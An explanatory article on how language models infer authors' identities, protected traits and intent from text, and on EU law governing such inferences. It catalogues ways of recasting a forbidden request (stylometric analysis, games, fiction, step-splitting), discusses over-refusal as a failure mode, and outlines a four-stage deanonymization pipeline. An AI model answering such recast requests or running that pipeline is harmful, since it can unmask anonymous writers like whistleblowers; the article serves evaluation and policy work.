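# Keeping Prohibited Inferences Prohibited When the Request Is Presented as Neutral Analysis

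## What the rule forbids and what it means to recast a request

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, can draw conclusions about people from their writing. A prohibited inference is a conclusion about a person that a rule says the model must not draw or state. The rule may come from a law, a company's policy, or a specification, which is a written statement of how a model should behave. A user can request such a conclusion directly, by naming it, or recast the request as something else, such as a linguistics exercise or a guessing game. A model that refuses the direct request may answer the recast one.

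### One post, three requests

Suppose a nurse posts four paragraphs on a public forum under a pseudonym, describing a hospital ward that hides its medication errors. She has also kept a nursing blog under her own name for ten years. A manager at the hospital pastes the post into a chat assistant and asks who wrote it. The manager might instead ask for a stylistic analysis of which habits of spelling, punctuation and phrasing stand out and which author they point to, or present the post as a puzzle and ask for a best guess at the solution. All three requests can lead the assistant to name the nurse.

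Published trials support this. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text, with no web access and no list of candidates. Their prompt combined the plain question with the stylistic one by asking the model to list the text's main features, support each with a quotation, mark which author it pointed to, weigh the evidence and then give a name. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model they tried, named the right reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. Framing the request as a puzzle also works. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument, Kelsey Piper, a journalist with a large body of signed work, describes submitting an unpublished film review as one item in a test of how many words a model needs to recognise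 an author. Claude Opus 4.7 and ChatGPT both named her. Results for less prolific writers are less consistent. In the April 2026 forum thread *Claude knows who you are*, one user got a list of stylistic markers and then a correct top guess, while another reported as many failures as successes and thought the successes owed more to topic than to style.

The stylistic request is the awkward one because part of it deserves an answer. A reply that lists only long sentences, British spelling and frequent semicolons gives the manager very little information, but adding whose blog reads like that gives the manager the name.

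### What counts as a prohibited inference

A model could draw three kinds of conclusions from the nurse's post. The first concerns protected attributes, which are traits such as ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation that law or policy shields from certain uses. For example, the model might conclude from her remarks about meals on night shifts that she has diabetes. The second concerns her identity. This includes naming her and any other deanonymization, which means linking an anonymous or pseudonymous text to a real person or to another account, even if no legal name comes out of it. The third concerns her intent, for example that she is about to take the ward's records to a newspaper. Intent is the hardest to check because a plan may exist only in the nurse's head, and she may drop it.

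For any of these, a rule can forbid the model to draw the inference, state it, or act on it. The model draws the inference if its internal computation settles on a name, even if it writes nothing about it. It can also act on the inference without stating it. For example, an assistant with access to the hospital's rota could move the nurse to another ward without printing her name, and a rule that only forbids stating the inference would not prevent this. Forbidding the model to draw the inference would cover all three cases, but an outsider would have trouble verifying compliance, and the model's own account of its reasoning is weak evidence. Piper found that the justifications were often nonsense even when the name was right. Claude, for instance, supported its correct answer with a claim about which films effective altruists love, and she doubts the claim is true.

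Inference also differs from looking up a recorded fact. If the nurse's forum profile gives her real name, a model that repeats it has inferred nothing, though it may have broken some other privacy rule. But the distinction soon becomes unclear. Among 1,559 public peer reviews that Desai and colleagues collected, 106 cited the reviewer's own work, and 82 of those spelled out the reviewer's name in the citation. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer in 80% of the 106 and in 17% of the rest. Even in the 82 reviews that contain the name, deciding that the person cited also wrote the review takes a short inference.

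### Stylometry, from word counts to Delta

The vocabulary of the stylistic request comes from stylometry, the measurement of writing style. Stylometry is a respectable discipline much older than language models, and its best-known use is authorship attribution, or identifying who wrote a text. In the nineteenth century, T. C. Mendenhall counted word lengths by hand because he believed their distribution formed a curve characteristic of each author. Laramée (2018), a tutorial that rebuilds the classic methods, describes this as a very blunt measure by today's standards.

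The founding success of authorship attribution was the unmasking of a pseudonym. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published the *Federalist Papers* in 1787 and 1788 as "Publius", and Hamilton and Madison later left conflicting claims to twelve of the essays. Average sentence length could not distinguish the two men, at 34.55 words for Hamilton and 34.59 for Madison. Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, turned to function words, the articles, prepositions and conjunctions that an author uses at much the same rate whatever the subject. A word like "war" is unreliable evidence because its frequency depends on the topic. The best single discriminator they found was "upon", which Hamilton used about three times per thousand words and Madison about once per six thousand.

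Mosteller and Wallace calculate how probable each word's count would be if Hamilton had written the paper, then divide that by the probability if Madison had. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution (the standard formula for rare events), the ratio for a word that occurs *x* times is (*H*/*M*)^*x* × e^(*M* − *H*), where *H* and *M* are the counts expected from Hamilton and Madison. They illustrate the method with a 2,000-word paper and simplified rates for three words.

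| Word | Count in the paper | Expected if Hamilton | Expected if Madison | Ratio, Hamilton to Madison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| also | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.10 |
| an | 7 | 12 | 9 | 0.37 |
| because | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.11 |

If the words are independent, the ratios multiply to about 0.042, or roughly 24 to 1 for Madison. Someone who started at even odds should now favour Madison at 24 to 1. But three words are too few to settle the question, because a historian who started at 1,000 to 1 for Hamilton should still favour Hamilton at about 42 to 1.

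The full study used 30 words and a different distribution, one that lets an author's rate vary between papers so that a single odd count doesn't dominate. Mosteller and Wallace tested the method on 98 papers of known authorship, and with one of their main settings it attributed every paper correctly. It attributed all twelve disputed essays to Madison, with odds of 210 to 1 in the weakest case, No. 55. Laramée notes that some later research is less clear-cut and suggests Hamilton and Madison co-wrote more of the series than anyone had suspected.

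Two candidates is a luxury. In 2002 John Burrows introduced Delta, which can compare one anonymous text with many authors at once. It takes the most frequent words in the whole collection and works out what share of each author's text each word makes up. For every word it then computes the average share across authors and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. Each author's share becomes a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below that average, and so does the share in the anonymous text. Delta is the mean absolute difference between the two sets of z-scores:

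Δ = (1/*n*) × Σ |*z*(text) − *z*(author)|

Delta attributes a text to the author with the lowest score. On the three words in the table, Delta is 8.3 for Hamilton and 7.9 for Madison, so it narrowly agrees with the earlier method. "Also" and "an" both favour Madison. "Because", which carried almost no weight before, favours Hamilton and cancels half of Madison's lead. The two men use it at nearly the same rate, so the standard deviation is tiny and the word's absence from the paper counts as a very large deviation. Real applications reduce the effect of such accidents by using more words and more authors. Laramée ran Delta with 30 words on *Federalist* No. 64 and got 1.53 for Jay, 1.61 for Madison and 1.77 for Hamilton. Jay is correct, but the draft later found in his papers is better evidence than a margin of 0.08. Delta also always returns a nearest author, even when the real one is not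 on the list.

*Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics* (Pronin and Kazartsev, 2026) breaks each Delta distance down into the contributions of single words, so that a scholar can see what drove the result and check it by close reading. This is good scholarly practice, but it also means that a list of the features pointing to an author can itself be an attribution with the evidence included.

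Classical stylometry had one practical limit, since the analyst had to supply the candidates and samples of their writing. To use it, the manager would have needed to suspect the nurse already. The models that Desai and colleagues tested were given neither candidates nor samples, and relied on what they had learned about writers during training.

### Profiling stops at a category

Author profiling estimates a writer's traits, such as age, gender or native language. Unlike attribution, it can succeed without identifying the writer. *Probing Cultural Signals in Large Language Models through Author Profiling* (Lafargue, Guerra-Adames et al., 2026) traces the task to 2009 work by Argamon and colleagues, which treated it as text classification, and to the PAN competitions, which supplied shared datasets. In the paper's experiment, open models inferred singers' gender and ethnicity from song lyrics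 alone, with ethnicity coded as one of six world regions. All the models did better than random guessing on both traits.

Juola (2006), in *Authorship Attribution*, does not separate the two tasks, defining attribution as inferring "characteristics of the author" from characteristics of the documents, which is broad enough to cover both. The distinction is useful to someone writing a rule because profiling risks exposing protected attributes, while attribution risks exposing the author's identity. But a profile can also help identify the author. In one case from Desai and colleagues, Fable 5.2 identified a journal reviewer from the reviewer's description of their own field, a specialist view on economic growth and wellbeing, and British spelling with faintly non-native syntax. The spelling and syntax are profiling evidence, and by the model's own account they ruled out most of the few remaining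 specialists.

### Kinds of recasting

A recast request usually takes one or more of these forms:

- Technical method: the user asks for the output of a procedure, such as a stylometric comparison, whose last step is the forbidden conclusion.
- Linguistic description: the user asks what the spelling, dialect or phrasing of a text suggests about whoever produced it.
- Game: the user makes the conclusion the answer to a riddle, a bet or a test of skill.
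- Hypothetical or fiction: the user attaches the real text to an imagined person and asks what would be true of that person.
- Professional purpose: the user offers an occupation or a project, such as journalism or security research, as the reason for wanting the conclusion.
- Splitting into steps: the user asks a series of questions, each harmless alone, whose answers together leave only one conclusion standing.

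A person can recast a request without acting in bad faith. The journalist may be a journalist, and Piper really was testing how much text a model needs. A request is recast if an answer would deliver the prohibited conclusion, which can be hard to see from the wording. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the titles and abstracts of 34 recent papers and asked it to name two researchers who work on each problem, stating explicitly that they were not asking who wrote the paper. For 53% of the papers, at least one of the two was an author. Naming two plausible experts discloses less than naming someone as the author, but it still narrows the candidates to very few people.

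### Two ways for the rule to go wrong

The first error is that the model doesn't apply the rule to the recast request. It declines to say who wrote the nurse's post, then names her at the end of a stylistic analysis. To measure this, a tester can compare the disclosure rate, the share of test requests on which the model states the prohibited conclusion, across matched direct and recast requests. If a model names the author on 5 of 100 direct requests and on 40 of 100 recast versions about the same texts, the disclosure gap is 35 percentage points. The tester also needs to consider the rates themselves. When Desai and colleagues asked for the name outright through the developers' programming interfaces, even the two models that refused most did so on under 2% of documents. When refusals are this rare, recasting the request can hardly increase disclosure, so a small gap would not be evidence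 that the model follows the rule.

The opposite error is over-refusal, which means refusing a request that the rule permits, such as a student's request to run Delta on the *Federalist Papers* or a novelist's question about why two characters sound alike. Lafargue and colleagues asked models for singers' ethnicity across thousands of songs to find out which groups the models misclassified. A model that refused every request that mentioned ethnicity would have blocked that study. It would still have given the manager the nurse's name, because the manager never used the word.

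## What language models can infer about a writer from text

A rule against naming the nurse matters only if a model can name her. If it can't, the fact that it doesn't name her is no evidence that the rule works. Current models are very good at identifying some writers and uneven at guessing traits, and the little evidence on intent suggests they are bad at inferring it.

Research on this began with Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*. Earlier privacy research on language models was mostly about whether someone could extract memorised training data. Staab and colleagues asked what a model could work out about a person from text in the prompt, and concluded that models could infer personal attributes at a scale not possible before. They also found that neither anonymising the text first nor training the model to behave well protected people effectively at the time.

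### Naming the author of a single text

The 55% that Desai and colleagues report for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from 15,136 reviews by 3,342 reviewers for ICML, a large machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public, so the model can't have memorised the answers. Co-author Hal Daumé III, who had co-chaired the 2020 programme, ran every query himself so that his colleagues never saw the reviews. Claude Opus 5.5 named 49% of the reviewers, Gemini 4 Argon 38%, GPT-6.1 Sol 22% and the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5%. These figures count answers with abbreviated first names or missing middle names as correct, and under exact matching Fable 5.2's figure drops to 50%.

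ICML reviewers publish a lot, usually under their own names, so Reddit is closer to the nurse's situation. Given 1,258 Reddit comments posted after its training data ended, Fable 5.2 correctly named the username for 31%. For comments by people with more than 500 posts in the same community over the previous year, it got 69% right. Reddit shows the username above every comment, so identifying it matters when the text appears elsewhere without it, such as on another site or under a throwaway account. However, the experiment used ordinary comments, and people may write more guardedly from a throwaway.

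How much of a writer's work the model has probably seen makes an enormous difference:

| Texts | Writers | Fable 5.2 names the writer |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments | no other activity in the community that year | 2% |
| Reddit comments | 1–50 posts | 13% |
| Reddit comments | more than 500 posts | 69% |
| Short stories and novel excerpts | no profile on the book site Goodreads | 4% |
| Short stories and novel excerpts | 1,000–10,000 Goodreads ratings | 50% |
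| Short stories and novel excerpts | more than 10,000 ratings | 100% |

People outside the companies can't check what went into the training data, so Desai and colleagues instead gave the model only a name or username and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified none of the ICML reviewers it rated 0 and 76% of those it rated 3. Opus 5.5's ratings were a better predictor than posting activity of which Reddit accounts it would identify. A nurse with a ten-year blog could get almost any rating, depending on whether the blog was in the training data and how much of it the model retained.

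A test of whether a model obeys a rule against naming people has to use texts by writers the model can recognise. If the model can't recognise them, its disclosure rate will be near zero whether or not it obeys the rule.

Longer texts also make writers easier to identify, at least for fiction. Fable 5.2 identified the author of 14% of the 29 stories under 500 words and 43% of the 30 stories over 4,000. In a smaller set of private reviews, it identified the writers of 68% of ordinary reviews but only 31% of the much shorter meta-reviews, in which a senior reviewer sums up the others. Two people wrote all the meta-reviews, so length may not fully explain the difference.

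More computation also puts more people at risk. Fable 5.2 scored about 90% at every level of reasoning effort on Reddit accounts it rated very familiar, but on accounts it rated only slightly familiar, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest level to 38% at the highest. The less familiar group had just 19 accounts, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain, but Opus 5.5 and Argon showed the same pattern.

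The prompt told models to give their best answer even when unsure, and to attach a probability. On the public texts, Fable 5.2 reported at least 25% confidence in a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. Its overall accuracy on these texts was 27%, so the remaining answers were right only about 7% of the time. Someone who acts only on the confident answers will usually have the right person, but someone who acts on every answer regardless of confidence, as an angry manager might, will usually accuse the wrong one.

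Much of the evidence that a model can use to identify a writer is in the subject matter. Desai and colleagues found that correct attributions of ICML reviews tended to cite technical reasoning and references to earlier work, while wrong ones focused on layout and structure. In the test where Opus 5.5 suggested researchers for 34 recent papers, it named an author for 12% of them when given five topic keywords and 53% when given titles and abstracts. When given the full text and asked who wrote the paper, it named an author for 76%. The full text contains more of both the author's style and ideas, so the last increase can't be credited to style alone.

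Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, reach a similar view from a narrower task. They gave Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model, a paper's title and abstract with five possible authors, all experts in the field. The model ranked the true author first 42% of the time, while twenty graduate researchers given the same kind of task managed 11%. Random guessing would give 20%, so something about the task seems to have misled the researchers, and chance is a safer comparison than their score. The task became much easier when the wrong candidates came from unrelated fields, which suggests that a good part of the signal is an author's research topic. A rule that mentions only "writing style" would not cover inferences from topic.

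Some experiments find weaker results. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a system built on GPT-4.1 that shortlisted possible authors for a news article, then compared their writing with it using measures such as sentence length and vocabulary. The shortlist of 20 included the real author for 1.2% of 1,000 articles when the system had only web search and the model's own knowledge, and for 78.1% when it had a prepared database of authors and their earlier work. GPT-4.1 is about a year and a half older than Fable 5.2, which probably explains some of the difference from Desai and colleagues' results. News articles are also edited, which may remove some of the author's style. But the database result makes even a weaker model worrying, because an employer often has this kind of database in the form of a staff list and a folder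 of staff emails.

### Linking a profile to a person

Investigators rarely rely on a single text. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave models a person's whole posting history and let them use other sources. They measured success by recall, the share of all targets correctly identified, and precision, the share of offered identifications that were correct. A system that offers an identification only when its confidence is high can have high precision but low recall.

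Their first experiment used an agent, a model that can run web searches and decide what to look up next. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their LinkedIn profiles, so their real identities were known. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, handles and other direct identifiers, and the agent then searched the web for the person described. It correctly identified 226 of the 338 users (67%), named the wrong person for 25, and gave no name for nearly all the others. When it named someone, it was right 90% of the time. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

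The researchers also tried the agent on a harder and more realistic set, interviews with scientists that Anthropic had partly redacted before publishing. Of 33 scientists who discussed their past research, the agent identified nine and got two wrong. There was no answer key, so these counts depend on the researchers' own checking.

Web search makes it hard to say what the model contributed and what the search engine did. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second, separate method that matches anonymous profiles against a fixed pool of candidates. It has four stages:

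1. Extract. A language model reads the posts and summarises whatever might help to identify the writer, such as demographic details, interests, writing habits and facts let slip in passing.
2. Search. Software turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and retrieves the nearest candidates.
3. Reason. A model compares the anonymous profile with the shortlist and picks the likeliest match. A stronger model can then check the choice.
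4. Calibrate. A model scores its confidence in each match, and the operator sets a threshold below which the system makes no guess. A higher threshold gives fewer errors and fewer identifications.

This method reached 45.1% recall at 99% precision when linking Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles. An adaptation of an older technique, first used to re-identify people in anonymised Netflix ratings, reached 0.1%. The search stage alone reached 4.4%, so most of the gain came from having a model reason about the shortlist. The method did far worse at linking Reddit users' accounts across film communities, with 2.8% recall at the same precision.

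None of the stages looks much like unmasking someone. Recruiters and researchers ask every day for summaries of a person's posts, searches for similar profiles and comparisons of two biographies. A skilled human investigator would recognise the same clues, as Staab and colleagues and later Lermen and colleagues point out, but using them now costs less.

The 99% precision may not hold outside the main tests. People who link their LinkedIn page in a forum profile aren't trying very hard to hide, and the researchers say such users are probably easier to find than most. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should still carry over to other people. Even if it does, precision may not, because every anonymous user in the main tests had a true match in the pool. Suppose an operator checks 10,000 accounts under those conditions. The method finds about 4,510 people and names about 46 wrongly. If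 only 100 of the 10,000 had a match, and recall and the number of wrong guesses stayed about the same, the operator would get around 45 correct names and 46 wrong ones, so only about half the names would be right.

### Traits: better than chance, often by guessing the majority

Studies of protected attributes are easy to misread, because a model can score well by always guessing the most common group. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) provide the best data on this problem in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*. They used 10,000 Twitter posts by 1,000 people who had reported their own demographics in a survey. As a side test, they asked three models to infer the writer's traits from a single post. GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash declined most of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually answered and gave the right race 79% of the time, but 79% of the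 writers were White. It correctly identified the race of 96% of White writers, 22% of Hispanic writers, 17% of Black writers and at most 3% of writers in each of the other groups.

The song-lyrics experiment by Lafargue and colleagues includes equal numbers from each group, so always guessing the same category gives no advantage. The table compares the results of their best model, Mistral-24B, with Claude's.

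| Study and text | Trait | Model accuracy | Always guessing one common category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lafargue and colleagues, lyrics | gender | 76% | 50% |
| Lafargue and colleagues, lyrics | one of six world regions | 44% | 17% |
| Pagan and colleagues, one post | gender | 69% | 54% |
| Pagan and colleagues, one post | political ideology | 35% | 31% |
| Pagan and colleagues, one post | race | 79% | 79% |

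For the other six traits that Pagan and colleagues tested, including age, income and religiosity, Claude did no better than the baseline.

The two studies differ in how much text they gave the model. The Twitter posts averaged only 92 characters. Lafargue and colleagues found that longer lyrics were easier to profile, and Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, found that accuracy on politics improved substantially when they combined predictions from many posts by the same user. A weak result on single posts therefore doesn't show that someone with a long posting history is hard to profile. Lafargue and colleagues also chose fairly small models to reduce the chance that a model had memorised the songs, so their figures may understate what a frontier model could do.

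Several models in the lyrics study defaulted to North America, so they correctly placed most North American singers but also assigned many others to the region. With the most elaborate prompt, Qwen-7B never gave Oceania or South America as an answer, although the researchers had balanced the data across regions. The explanations can be worse than the guesses. For a song by the South African singer Miriam Makeba, the smallest model, DeepSeek-1.5B, produced an explanation that linked gold and the transatlantic slave trade to African American history, then gave Asia as the narrative's origin.

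Much simpler tools can find some of the same signals. *Hidden Signals in Language* (Agarwalla and Sayer, 2026) converted more than a million Reddit comments into embeddings, the numerical form that language models work with, and trained basic classifiers on them to predict gender, age, country and personality type. It reports gains in F1, a score that combines precision and recall, over always guessing the most common group. Gender had the largest gain, at 0.25, and the four personality traits had the smallest, at 0.20 to 0.23. These gains look larger than they are because the baseline is low. On an evenly split yes-or-no trait, always giving the same answer scores 0.33 and tossing a coin scores about 0.50, so a gain of 0.25 means a score near 0.58. The study also selected promising combinations of trait and forum beforehand, and some comments state the answer openly. The results still establish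 that the signals survive in embeddings, whether or not a model ever puts them into words.

Names are a much stronger clue to ethnicity than prose. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, tested models on voter records from Florida and North Carolina that included people's self-reported race. On samples balanced by race, the best accuracy was 84.7%, against 68.2% for the standard method, which combines surname with place of residence. A rule against identifying writers therefore also helps prevent inferences about protected attributes, because once a model has named the nurse, it may be able to infer her ethnicity more reliably from her name than from her four paragraphs about medication errors.

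### Answers with no evidence behind them

Models sometimes infer a writer's traits even when the text contains no evidence of them. For *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) collected 212 everyday questions with no demographic clues, such as what to know before going on a cruise. They asked 18 models to infer the questioner's gender, race, social class, education, and whether the person lived in a city or the countryside. The correct response was always to abstain. Grok-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a GPT-4.1 model assigned traits to nearly every questioner, while GPT-5 almost never did. Model size didn't explain the differences, since some mid-sized models guessed more often than larger ones.

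The guesses skewed heavily toward well-off, highly educated White men living in cities. Models chose "female" mainly for questions about care, teaching, hospitality or travel planning, and they took a technical tone as a sign that the questioner was male. One model guessed that the cruise question came from a well-off White woman, partly because the questioner was planning ahead. Some models acknowledged that they were speculating but still gave an answer.

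Because the prompt asked for these guesses, the study measures how readily a model goes along with a request it has no basis for answering. It doesn't show that models sort their users this way in ordinary conversation. Panda and colleagues tried to test that by comparing a model's normal answer with answers written for a man and for a woman. In the three models they checked, the normal answer was slightly closer to the version for the gender the model had guessed. The guess may shape the answer, or the topic may shape both. For example, a question about servers could lead to a technical answer and, separately, to the guess "male." Adding an instruction to abstain removed most of the guesses about gender and race, but some about education remained.

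Wrong inferences matter as much as correct ones to someone writing a rule, because a false statement that the nurse has diabetes could also damage her at work, and the hospital may have no way to tell whether it is true. The disclosure rate therefore has to count every prohibited conclusion in the model's output, including those with no basis.

### Intent is mostly untested

There is little evidence on how well language models can infer a writer's intent from text. Most of the relevant research is about deception, which is related but involves only the intent to mislead. A nurse who plans to go to a newspaper, for example, may have written nothing false.

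*A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey. It pools results from 3,653 computer models that classify statements as truthful or deceptive from the words alone. Average accuracy was 74.4% on sets with equal numbers of truthful and deceptive statements. Large language models did slightly worse than simple statistical classifiers, perhaps because researchers mostly prompted them without training them for the task. The literature search ended in March 2025, so the survey provides little evidence about the newest models. The underlying evidence is also weak, because only about 12% of the 289 reports used statements whose truth was fully verifiable, and over 40% dealt with fake reviews. The finding closest to intent comes from earlier studies, in which classifiers trained on deceptive opinions fell to chance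 level on deceptive intentions.

In a newer experiment, Markowitz and Levine (2026, *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*) had four language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, judge 700 statements from sources such as court testimony and interviews about cheating. The models were right in about 54.5% of 39,200 judgments, which is in the usual range for people. For half of the judgments, the models could first consult academic work on one of seven theories of deception. This did not change their accuracy, but models guided by one theory called 32% of statements truthful, while models guided by another called 88% truthful. A person who asks for an analysis "according to" a particular theory may therefore be choosing the verdict without knowing it, and the result will read like expert opinion.

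Neither study tested whether a model can infer a writer's plans from text. Such a test would need texts written before the event and a reliable record of what the writers had intended, including those who later changed their minds.

Even a fairly good detector would often flag the wrong writers, because most of the intentions people want to detect are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 writers have the intent, and the detector has 80% sensitivity (it flags 80% of those who have the intent) and 90% specificity (it clears 90% of those who don't).

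| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the intent | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Does not | 999 | 8,991 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,007 | 8,993 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,007 writers the detector flags, only 8 have the intent, or about 0.8%. It flags roughly 125 innocent people for each person it correctly flags, and it misses two of the ten writers who do have the intent. Its overall accuracy is 90%, lower than the 99.9% it would achieve by clearing everybody.

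These assumptions are generous. If the detector's sensitivity and specificity were both 74.4%, the average from the deception survey, it would flag about 7 people correctly and 2,557 wrongly. A detector that still found eight of the ten would need a specificity of about 99.92% for half of its flags to be correct. A manager who used the detector first assumed above to screen 10,000 staff posts for future whistleblowers would receive a list of 1,007 names, with no indication of which eight were correct.

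## What laws and AI companies currently prohibit

A developer who wants to stop a model from naming the nurse can start from European law, if people in the EU can use the model, and from the published policies of the company that made it. Some of these rules may apply because of the data someone supplies, others because of the method, the purpose or the conclusion. When the hospital manager rewords a request for the nurse's name as a stylistic analysis, the apparent method and purpose change, but the data (the pasted post) and the conclusion (the name) stay the same. Rules that depend on the data or the conclusion should therefore be harder to avoid by rewording. But two of the three most relevant bans in the EU's AI law depend on biometric data, and a forum post probably isn't biometric.

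### Three bans in the AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, bans a short list of practices. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Authorities have been able to enforce them since August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

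The most detailed guide to the bans is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025). It isn't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission wrote it partly to help national authorities enforce the bans. The bans cover using a system as well as supplying it, so both the company behind a chat assistant and a hospital that uses one must comply. The Act doesn't cover personal, non-professional activity, so a curious neighbour could try to unmask the nurse without breaking it.

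Article 5(1)(g) bans systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by race, religion or philosophical belief, political views, union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. The list omits health, so a system that diagnosed the nurse's diabetes from her voice would not break this particular ban. One exception covers labelling or filtering a lawfully acquired biometric dataset, for example to check that it represents all ethnic groups. Another covers a feature that is ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons, such as a filter that lets online shoppers preview a product on their own faces.

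Whether the ban applies depends largely on the data a system uses. In one of the Commission's examples, a system breaks the ban by guessing users' political orientation from the faces in their uploaded photos to send them targeted messages. But the Commission says that biometric categorisation does not include sorting people by their social media activity, so Article 5(1)(g) would not apply if the system made the same guesses from users' written posts.

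Article 5(1)(f) bans systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission interprets "emotions" broadly to include intentions, and warns against evading the ban by calling an emotion an attitude. It counts recruitment as part of the workplace. It interprets the exceptions narrowly. A system for spotting burnout among staff doesn't qualify as medical, and preventing theft doesn't qualify as safety, which means protecting life and health. The ban stops a call centre from using voice recognition to track its employees' anger, but not its customers' anger.

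The Commission reads Article 5(1)(f) as covering only emotion inferences drawn from biometric data, although the article's text does not mention biometric data. It takes that limit from the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system, arguing that the two provisions should have a similar scope. If the Court of Justice disagreed, the ban could also cover an employer who runs staff emails through a language model to find out who is angry.

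Article 5(1)(d) bans assessing or predicting the risk that a person will commit a criminal offence if the assessment rests solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. The ban applies even if no biometric data is used. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate things like someone's health, reliability or behaviour. The ban does not apply to a system that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. A police force might try to avoid the ban by adding one token fact to a profile, so the Commission requires any extra elements to be "real, substantial and meaningful".

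Suppose the manager asks whether the nurse is likely to leak patient records. Article 5(1)(d) may apply if a leak would be a crime and the model judges only from her tone and personality. It doesn't apply if she could lawfully take the records to a newspaper, even though the model would be making much the same guess. The Commission's examples mostly involve public bodies such as police forces and tax authorities, so it is also unclear how far the ban covers a private hospital.

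### Is writing style biometric?

The Act defines biometric data as personal data that comes from technical processing of someone's "physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics". The European Commission seems to read this as excluding writing style, though one could argue that writing is behaviour and that computing a Delta score is technical processing. The Commission describes behavioural biometrics in terms of movements, gestures and motor skills, and its examples include signatures, gait, voice, keystrokes and eye tracking, all of which involve what a body does. It says that a system that infers emotions from written text to define the style or tone of an article doesn't use biometric data, but a system that infers them from the way someone types does.

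So the same inference about the nurse can be legal or illegal depending on how the hospital captures her writing. The hospital would break the ban on emotion inference if its software timed her keystrokes while she wrote a report at work and inferred that she was angry. At least on the Commission's interpretation, the ban would not cover a manager who pasted the finished report into a chat assistant and got the same answer.

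The Commission's example concerns the tone of an article, so it doesn't quite settle whether measurements that single out one author are biometric. The Act's definition is also wider than the one in EU data protection law, which also requires the data to allow or confirm a person's unique identification. Function-word counts that distinguish one author from all others might meet even that stricter test, but a court would first have to accept that writing style is a behavioural characteristic of the relevant kind, which the Commission's focus on bodily movement makes unlikely.

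Even if a court did accept it, Article 5 would not prohibit identifying the nurse. The Commission treats categorising people and identifying them as separate activities, and the Act's ban on biometric identification covers only real-time use by law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces. The decision would matter much more for protected attributes, because inferring the nurse's religion from her prose would then be illegal. Some other biometric systems would count as "high-risk", meaning legal but regulated. According to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*, the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027.

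The EU amended Article 5 in 2026. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) reports two new prohibitions, which apply from 2 December 2026. Cuatrecasas explains that they cover non-consensual sexual content and child sexual abuse material. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) lists the amendment's key changes. None concerns the three bans described above, but one concerns the use of sensitive data to detect and correct bias, which could matter to researchers who audit models in the way Lafargue and colleagues did with song lyrics.

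### Sensitive conclusions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, offers more protection against inferences from text. Article 9 prohibits processing personal data that reveals racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. The prohibition also covers data about health, sex life and sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone. Exceptions include explicit consent, legal claims, some scientific research, and data that the person has "manifestly made public".

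Article 9 covers data "revealing" certain traits, and the Court of Justice ruled in August 2022, in case C-184/20, that data can reveal a trait without stating it. Lithuanian law required the head of a publicly funded body to declare private interests, and the authorities published such declarations online, with details that could include a partner's name. A declaration didn't state anyone's sexual orientation, but a reader could often deduce it from the partner's name, so the Court held that publishing such data counts as processing sensitive data.

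Two later judgments make this rule harder to avoid by rewording a request. In case C-252/21 (2023), which involved Meta, the Court held that the prohibition doesn't depend on whether the revealed information is correct or whether the company was trying to obtain it. In case C-21/23 (2024), it held that orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data even though the customer might be buying for someone else. So a wrong guess that the nurse has diabetes can still fall under Article 9, and the manager can't avoid that by saying the request was only about style.

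Under this broad interpretation, data counts as sensitive whenever someone could deduce a sensitive fact from it, so better models make more data sensitive. An ordinary reader in 2022 might have learned nothing from the nurse's remarks about meals on night shifts, but a model today could infer a probable illness from them. Applied strictly, Article 9 could cover almost any long posting history, including one that a researcher wants to study for harmless reasons. The Court has not set a numerical threshold for how probable the deduction must be.

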